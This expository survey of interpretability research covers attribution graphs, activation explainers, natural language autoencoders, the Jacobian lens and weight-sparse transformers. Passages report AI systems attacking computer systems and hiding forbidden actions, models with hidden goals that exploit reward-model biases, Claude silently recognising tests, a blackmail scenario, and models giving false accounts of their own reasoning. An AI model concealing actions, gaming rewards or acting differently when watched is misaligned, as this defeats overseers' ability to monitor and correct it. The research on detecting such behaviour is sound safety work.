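They then tried to automate the judgement. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the correct feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

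| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most strongly | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus 4.7 did little better than chance when given only the texts, which are the usual basis for labels. Information about connections helped, though the model still often ranked the wrong feature first. The ten groups were deliberately difficult and too few for a precise estimate. Even so, the test shows a weakness in automatic labels that a better language model may not fix, because the texts may not contain the information it needs. Anthropic regards adding connections to automated descriptions as promising.

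Choosing a feature from a short list is also just a small part of reading a graph. An automated system would have to group the features, propose a mechanism and design interventions that could disprove it. Haklay and colleagues built an agent that did some of this for attention heads, but it started from a circuit that people had already found.

### From full decomposition to near-term safety work

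Anthropic's leadership initially took the 2025 results as a sign that much more was within reach. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, meaning a scan that could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models. He also set Anthropic the goal of making interpretability able to detect most problems in a model by 2027. He considered the work urgent because AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before anyone understood how they worked.

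Amodei acknowledged that researchers had so far found only a small number of circuits, by hand. He expected a model to contain millions, and wrote that Anthropic was working on ways to find them automatically. At three hours per circuit, a million circuits would take one person working 2,000 hours a year about 1,500 years.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes the earlier focus as a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it is also studying models at other levels of abstraction. One of its newer tools, the Jacobian lens,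 reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers (Anthropic, *Circuits Updates*, October 2026).

Lindsey gives several reasons for the change:

- **Current safety work needs interpretability.** Developers have to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will affect later models.
- **Written reasoning may become less informative.** Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of a model's reasoning stays internal, developers will need to monitor activations directly.
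- **Real incidents need investigation.** Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Finding out why often depends on what was happening inside the model at the time.

These reasons concern what developers need soon and would apply even if full decomposition were going well, so the change does not prove that decomposition cannot work. It does show that a team with a large transcoder, its own graph software and full access to Claude now expects other work to be more useful in the near term. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. Barez and colleagues still list complete mechanistic understanding as one of six research directions in the field.

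The new priorities are closer to Amodei's goal for 2027 than they may seem, because detecting most problems does not require an account of every circuit. Investigating an incident also resembles the task attribution graphs were designed for, which is explaining why a model produced a particular output. But in 2025, it took hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of tens of words, and Anthropic acknowledged that the reasoning of modern models runs to thousands of words.

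## Training models to put activations into words

People still have to group the features in an attribution graph and work out the mechanism themselves. Activation explainers are language models that researchers train to do the interpreting, either by describing another model's activations or by answering questions about them. Language models already label single SAE features, but they usually work from example texts, whereas an activation explainer takes the activation itself as input.

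### Steinhardt's proposal

Steinhardt (2025), in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, argues for training AI assistants to do interpretability. He was replying partly to Google DeepMind's case for proxy tasks and partly to a defence of full reverse engineering. He thinks that proxy tasks give too little weight to the way networks build complex computations out of simpler ones, and that full reverse engineering is indirect and may be impossible. His alternative has three steps:

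1. Choose a task that an assistant can do well only if it has learned something important about a network's internals, such as predicting the results of interventions.
2. Train an assistant on this task with a large amount of data.
3. Make what the assistant has learned available to people, for example by forcing the information through a narrow channel that they can inspect.

Steinhardt writes that this approach feels "most aligned with the bitter lesson", because more data and computation directly improve the assistant. It also gives interpretability a score that is hard to dispute, which the field has lacked, because a prediction about a model's behaviour turns out to be right or wrong. He expects that an assistant trained with enough data and computation would understand the whole network. It remains open whether that understanding is sufficient if no person shares it.

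The third step is the hardest to score. Steinhardt suggests rewarding the assistant based on how well people can answer questions with its help, and using another language model in place of the people during training.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

Steinhardt's main example is a system he built with colleagues at the research organisation Transluce. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. An encoder compresses Llama's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions using only that list.

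At each token, the encoder reads the activation a from a middle layer and computes

z = TopK(W_enc a + b)

a′ = W_emb z

The dictionary has 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 largest scores, as in a top-k SAE, and W_emb turns the result into a vector that the decoder can take as input. The main difference from an SAE is the training, which rewards the encoder for passing on whatever helps the decoder predict what comes next:

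1. Take 48 tokens of web text and cut them into three parts of 16.
2. Run Llama on the first two parts, and encode its activations from the middle part.
3. Give the decoder these concepts, and have it predict the last part one token at a time.
4. Adjust the encoder and decoder together to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens of the last part, concepts)

The decoder starts as a copy of Llama, and training adds a small set of new weights. In a second stage, Huang and colleagues freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as their employment. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to produce concepts that are useful for many questions. The decoder receives these concepts instead of the original activations, so people can trace each answer to a few of them.

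The first stage departs slightly from Steinhardt's proposal because it trains the decoder to predict the actual web text rather than Llama's behaviour. Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match Llama's predictions, with slightly worse results.

**Effects of more training.** Huang and colleagues trained versions on 18 to 144 million tokens. The decoder's predictions kept improving, but the gains in how easily the concepts could be labelled automatically levelled off after about 100 million tokens. An ordinary SAE with 50 active features overtook these versions on automatic labelling once both had trained on more than 36 million tokens. SAEs trained to preserve Llama's outputs instead of its activations also levelled off, which suggests the objective is the cause. The group thinks the objective may be too easy to satisfy.

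On questions about gender and age, which were kept out of the second stage, the decoder needed 36 million training tokens to match LatentQA, an earlier explainer that reads the full activations. After that much training, readability came with little loss of accuracy on this task.

The researchers asked Llama for prime numbers between the 9,950th and the 9,999th, which it could not produce unaided, and included each answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to produce a made-up clever calculation. The decoder revealed the hint far more often. It did best when the researchers removed the 16-concept limit at test time, and with the limit in place it had some success only after 72 million tokens of training. But anyone could have found the hint by reading the prompt. The test shows that the decoder's output can be accurate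 where Llama's own account is false, but not that the decoder can find information that only the activations contain.

In a stricter test, the researchers gave Llama the prompt "Hi." and added a steering vector for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, to its activations, so the text held no clue to the concept. The decoder named a directly relevant concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama itself, although it had not been trained on steered activations. But when the researchers looked up the 16 dictionary entries closest to each vector, the SAE's labels were directly relevant slightly more often than the encoder's.

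Huang and colleagues also used the concepts to check surprising answers from the decoder. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, the decoder attributed about half of the refusals to concern about legal liability, whereas Llama usually cited the user's safety. In 48 of the 50 cases, a highly active concept had a label that mentioned legal contexts. That label also mentions full stops, so the concept may be active on many sentences unrelated to law.

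The evidence is better for Llama's tendency to call 9.11 larger than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had corrected such errors by suppressing date-related neurons.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, dropped the list of concepts and trained language models to answer any question about an activation directly. The question contains placeholder tokens, and at each of them the researchers add an activation v from the target model to the oracle's own activation h:

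h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without further adjustment. The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Example of a question | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | What is the assistant's tone? | The instructions the model had received |
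| Classification | Is this sentiment positive? | Seven existing labelled datasets |
| Context prediction | Which tokens come next? | The text itself |

Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters, compared with thousands for a cross-layer transcoder on a model of similar size.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with hidden knowledge or behavior. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time without having been trained on activations from these models, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, on a 70-billion-parameter model that secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The oracles matched or beat the best prompting method in two of the three tests of this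 kind.

Training on all three kinds of task gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. Adding context prediction improved most results even when the researchers held the number of examples at 400,000, and using the full million improved them further. Context prediction needs no labels, so its supply of examples is practically unlimited, which allows the sort of scaling that Sutton argues for.

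The oracles also guess, since they are not trained to express uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles frequently give wrong answers. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found them of little use on safety-relevant tasks. A later paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, reports that the oracles gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently made up details when the researchers pressed for them.

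In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the training questions. Many were about details that the activations probably did not contain, which rewards guessing. For the replacement set, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the later part. The question was meant to be unanswerable from the text of the earlier part, but might be answerable from its activations.

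The new questions raised the score on the group's benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Reading several layers at once, training on the model's own writing and adding the activations more strongly raised it further, to 0.435. A score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

Asking repeatedly also helps. On a secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers and accepted one only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced one. Even so, they call the gains in capability marginal. The oracles still hallucinate often, and in many settings people can learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning.

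### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's training requires questions whose answers researchers can obtain, such as which words come next, but nobody knows the full contents of an activation. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that avoids this requirement. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model together. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Their score is

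variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Claude Opus 4.5 first reads passages and lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Learning to imitate these lists brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training favours those that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of the explanations. The finished autoencoders score 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the score by about the same amount.

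This score does not require readable text. In some early experiments without the imitation stage, the explanations turned into gibberish while the score went up. Starting from readable summaries and penalising large departures from them kept the explanations in ordinary English, although their writing quality still declined during training.

Other evidence later confirmed the method's best result. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. That language appeared in the explanations well before the model used it, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue to it. This led researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

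Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model with a hidden goal that Marks and colleagues had built. An AI agent investigated the model without access to its training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent found the root cause in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder, and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

The researchers also used the explanations to detect whether Claude recognises tests without saying so. They read explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if any explanation referred to an evaluation. This happened on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Claude never mentioned a test in its responses to the destructive-action tests.

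Training and running the verbalizer takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of explanations by averaging activations over a stretch of text. Averaging over stretches up to the length of an invented passage made the invented information easier to detect, because its signal was present throughout the passage. But averaging made secret words harder to find, because their signal was concentrated at one point.

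### Three ways to be right without reading the model

A fluent explainer can produce a convincing answer that reveals nothing new about the target model. It can work out the prompt from the activations and answer from that text, which researchers call text inversion. Since it is also a language model, it can answer from what it learned in its own training, or it can make something up. Researchers have designed separate controls for each of these problems.

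*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested for text inversion by giving a language model the prompt and the question but no activations. The tasks came from earlier work on explainers and included naming a country's currency. For Llama, a trained explainer and the text-only model both averaged 64%. For Ministral, another 8-billion-parameter model, the explainer averaged 61% and the text-only model 68%. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations, and answering from these reconstructions worked about as well as the explainer on most tasks. Success on such tasks is therefore not evidence that an explainer has extracted any information from the activations beyond what is in the prompt.

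Li and colleagues then tested whose knowledge an explainer reports. They taught a target model facts about fictional people and gave it prompts about them. The explainer had never learned these facts, so it could get them reliably only from the activations. Its accuracy depended on how easy the facts were to guess:

| Facts the target model learned | Country | Favourite food | Favourite music |
|---|---|---|---|
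| Typical of what the person's name suggests | 72% | 19% | 33% |
| The same facts, shuffled between people | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Made-up names and made-up facts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers also reversed the roles, so that only the explainer had knowledge of the made-up facts. It answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact, whereas a faithful explainer would have scored zero. This shows directly that its answers came from its own knowledge.

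Activation oracles did somewhat better on a similar test with shuffled facts. Karvonen and colleagues report about 14% accuracy for the open models, up from 5% without the oracle training, and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The oracles had not learned the facts, so some of the information probably came from the activations. The fine-tuned open models could answer more than 80% of the questions when asked directly, so their oracles still missed most of the information. Part of the gap may be due to the prompts, which contained only a name and might not have brought every fact into the activations.

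The hidden-goal experiment lacks this control. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the autoencoder from the model with the hidden goal, so the verbalizer started with the same information as its target. That makes sense for an audit, where any way of finding the truth is acceptable, but it means the experiment's success does not prove that the information came from the activations.

### Checks on invented claims

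The verbalizer also makes false statements about the text in front of the model. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors were common and did not become rarer with training. They tested several ways to recognise them:

- Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations.
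- Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more often true than claims that appeared once.
- Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one on average, but the difference was too noisy to judge single claims.

They also checked whether the explanations contained a private code between the two copies. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

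All of these checks use claims about the text, which anyone can verify. But the main reason to use the method is to learn what a model believes, and there are no known answers to check those claims against. The researchers therefore tested the measurement of how often Claude recognizes tests by changing the situation and seeing whether the measured rate of recognition changed. Steering Claude towards the idea of being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away from it lowered the rate. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged. This is good evidence that the measurement tracks something real, but the percentages depend on arbitrary choices such as the number of tokens sampled. In a blackmail scenario, the method found less awareness than Claude expressed openly, and this awareness was missing even from explanations of tokens next to the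 open statement.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training score. Reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but a false description can contain that information too. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "Paris" for every passage about London and "London" for every passage about Paris. The reconstructor could learn the swap and recover every activation, although all the explanations would be wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

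Experiments in which researchers edit an explanation partly answer this objection. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number but told in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference as a steering vector. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. A similar edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the planned rhyme of a couplet about half the time. At least in these cases, the words meant what they appeared to mean. The experiments provide less evidence about whether the rest of each explanation is accurate.

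### Whether explanations add to the transcript

Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model uses but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer, using either the text or the autoencoder's explanations of Qwen's activations. Qwen was more accurate with the explanations under almost all of 32 wordings of the question. The explainer was built from Qwen3-8B, so a more knowledgeable model was not supplying the answers at this stage. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone. For a model as small as Qwen, giving the text to a stronger model may be simpler than reading activations, but developers of the most capable models don't have a stronger model to use.

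Results are worse for predicting what a model would do if something changed, the task closest to Steinhardt's proposal. Bazzani and Mossing cite an August 2026 study in which several methods based on activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little information about how the model would behave under different conditions. If so, a better explainer will not help, and researchers will have to run the altered prompt to find out.

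More training does not reliably fix the other weaknesses either. Scores on every test that Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved over the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. After that, the explanations became less informative about how Qwen solved maths problems and about the period of a book, even though reconstruction kept improving. SAEs and transcoders had the same problem.

When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accurate claims throughout training, the explanations made fewer errors, mainly by becoming vague. Adding the reward only for a final 50 rounds made claims more accurate with little loss elsewhere. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead score an explanation by the whole range of activations that would fit it. On three model families, this kept the gains in useful information while slowing the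 growth of invented claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes the more drastic step of training the model under study so that its activations are easier to decode.

### The Jacobian lens

If the trouble comes from the explainer's ability to guess, another option is to do without one. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, converts an activation into a ranked list of words by a fixed calculation. It measures how a small change in the activation would change what the model is likely to write, now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

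J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at that layer, and h_final is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Any single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to talk about a concept with the use it happens to make of the concept there, and averaging isolates the general tendency. To read an activation, they apply this matrix and then the model's own final step:

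word scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token. The logit lens, an older method, leaves out J_ℓ and so assumes that every layer represents information in the same way. Its results are unreadable in earlier layers, where the new lens can often produce meaningful words.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply. The lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the response. The lens contains no knowledge of its own and a question can't bias its output, so it can't produce a made-up account as an explainer can. It also uses far less compute, since reading an activation takes a couple of matrix multiplications instead of 500 generated tokens.

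The drawback is a much poorer vocabulary. The basic lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Without grammar, a list of words can include "reward" but can't show that the model expects a reward for even numbers, so people have to infer the connection and may get it wrong.

Interventions can test such a reading. In some safety evaluations, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations sometimes made the model misbehave in ways it had not before. In a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". The autoencoder had produced similar terms for a model with the same kind of hidden goal. Agreement between two different methods is more convincing than either result alone, because the lens's output could not have been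 a guess.

The 2026 paper also claims that the representations the lens finds work like a "global workspace". In neuroscience, global workspace theory is the idea that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The researchers report that Claude can describe these representations, control them on request and reason with them. When they suppressed the representations, Claude still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

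Anthropic published invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), including one in which Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens clearly finds something significant, whether or not the comparison with the brain holds, but warns that it is easy to read too much into after-the-fact explanations.

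## Networks whose own neurons and connections can be read

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and activation explainers are all trained models that researchers use to interpret another network, and they can misrepresent it. Two recent lines of work return to the network's own neurons and weights. In the first, OpenAI has trained small transformers with so few connections that people can follow them one by one. The second is the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* by Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who co-wrote *Zoom In*. Cammarata argues that ordinary networks do not need to be untangled.

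### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, and each neuron has thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. Each network starts dense, and the number of nonzero weights falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

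A neuron with only a few dozen connections cannot easily share a concept with many other neurons. Researchers hope that training will then give each concept its own neuron.

To measure whether this worked, the researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The parts are much finer than in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. A node is a single neuron or a single channel, meaning one number in an attention head or in what a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. The search gives every node an adjustable number and keeps the node if that number is positive. Otherwise it freezes the node at its average activation over the training text. Gradient descent adjusts all these numbers together to reduce

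task loss + c × number of nodes kept

where c sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

### The circuit for closing a quotation mark

Python accepts single or double quotation marks around a piece of text, but the closing mark must match the opening one. One of the sparse models does this as follows:

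1. Two neurons in the first MLP read the opening mark. One is active on either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value.
3. The query at the last token is always about the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark, wherever it is.
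4. The head copies the value to the last token. A positive value raises the score of the double mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single mark.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The model can still do the task when the researchers freeze everything else, but does badly when they remove only these nodes. The two neurons and two attention channels have just 41 connections in total, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think a researcher might have found the circuit without starting from the task.

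A second circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head detects a nested list when the average is high enough. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the model should fail on long nested lists. The model did fail on them, even without pruning, and so did dense models of similar ability. This failure is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's score, because it confirms a prediction about the full model.

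Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each, far less than the months spent on Chinchilla. But they chose the circuits for their apparent simplicity, and their models are far smaller than Chinchilla. The bracket circuit's main channels have 283 connections, and the components left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without data from the task.

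### The price of readability

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary text. For a model of fixed size, zeroing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both circuit size and predictions, so the method benefits from scale. More training text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. The team has not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability.

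Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. AI chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but a sparse model's scattered zeros break up the blocks. On an H100, the units for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models of this kind ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

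Unlike the chess knowledge in Sutton's essay, the sparsity rule contains no human knowledge about its subject, in this case Python. It still does badly by his standard, because a developer with a fixed budget would get a much weaker model by using it. The team instead suggests building readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and looking for the same circuits in larger dense models.

They also tried coupling a sparse model to an existing dense one through "bridges", which translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second example, about colons and line breaks, worked less well.

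Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a new model. They approximate a dense weight matrix W by the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

Each unit between the sparse factors A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Replacing a single matrix this way matched the fidelity of transcoders with less than 1% of the data, and the resulting circuits needed fewer connections. The largest model tested has 27 billion parameters, but all the attention and MLP matrices were replaced only in GPT-2 small, where the factors needed further training. Sparse weights also do not guarantee a simpler computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation.

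### Drori's replication

In 2026, Drori, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, trained sparse models on simple English stories and repeated the main comparison. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model, and the circuits looked readable. On the third task, predicting a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference was smaller.

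Drori then checked whether the circuits described what the full models did. Several did not:

- **A nonsense task.** The model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", in a place where the right word was "he" or "she". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had never learned any such rule. The real task took about 10 nodes.
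- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token and still gives the right answer, because the remaining value channels are almost silent except on names.
- **Changed roles.** One node is active on male names in the full model and on female names in the pruned one.

The most worrying result came from a simplified version of IOI, with prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the answer is "him". The two names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that does not fit the second name. The full model does not use this shortcut, since it was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and many of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss got almost every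 same-gender prompt wrong.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. The criticism may be too harsh on the original circuits. Drori set deleted nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activations, which Drori concedes may be more faithful. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that using average activations is a weak test. A stricter test replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's activation with values it takes on other text, and their early circuits did much worse on it.

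In a comment on the replication, a researcher who works on splitting weights into components reported similar problems. In a very large network, a search can delete important nodes whose effects cancel out, so the few nodes left can be made to produce almost any answer. The commenter recommended testing circuits by deleting supposedly irrelevant nodes, chosen either at random or to make the circuit fail, and suspected that recent circuits made of neurons might have the same fault.

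### Explaining one weight at a time

Pruning starts from a task, and a circuit that fits the task may not fit the model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, start from a single weight instead. They set it to zero, find where in a body of text the model's predictions change most, and show those passages to a language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash. The language model writes about 100 short programs, each a guess at where the weight matters. To test a guess, the researchers leave the weight at zero except where the program says it matters:

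recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

A good guess recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. A guess that covers more than half of the text does not count. These are the shares of nonzero weights with a successful explanation:

| Model | On the text used to write the explanation | Reliably, on new text |
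|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The drop in the last column shows that a language model can easily describe the sample instead of the weight. Sparse training still makes a large difference after this check, and the test does not use the pruning method that Drori criticised. But 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable short explanation of this kind. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not everything it does.

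### The case against superposition

Cammarata's argument concerns ordinary dense networks. In 2020 he and his colleagues presented two signs that networks combine unrelated things: a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, and a car feature spread over dog neurons. He now thinks they misread both. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that he attributes the neuron's response to a V shape that cats and cars share. He writes that no later neuron reads the supposed car signal from the dog neurons. Superposition requires something to read the signal, since otherwise the network has stored nothing. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure superposition requires.

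He blames the unreadable last layer of InceptionV1 on problems with its architecture, and says weak tools made them look worse. When he retrained the network with later architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, which larger networks split into neurons for particular kinds. This counts against the view that networks combine unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, because the smallest networks should then have done so the most.

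Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to several things without superposition, for example because the features are perpendicular but do not line up with the neurons. Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition may exist elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. She thinks it would create too much interference in the MLP neurons. If so, a researcher who can read every neuron would still need another way to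 read the residual stream.

### What counts as one job

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons with ReLU never go below zero, but most current models use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the same input:

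activation = SiLU(g) × u

The gate g and the second reading u are weighted sums with different weights. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The gate therefore decides whether the neuron responds strongly, and u decides the sign:

| Gate g | Second reading u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
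| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |

When a neuron's activation is negative, the neuron adds the reverse of its usual pattern to the residual stream. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that strong activations of opposite sign come from almost perpendicular directions in the input. It is therefore reasonable to count a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, and a researcher who mixes them could mistake two interpretable units for one neuron that is hard to interpret.

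The estimate also depends on how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it. One pole is strongly active on text about the *Titanic* and weakly active on text about other voyages and steam engines. Researchers would count one function if they included only the strong activations, and perhaps three if they included them all. Cammarata says the figure changes with this threshold and with what someone regards as one thing, and he offers it only as a rough guide.

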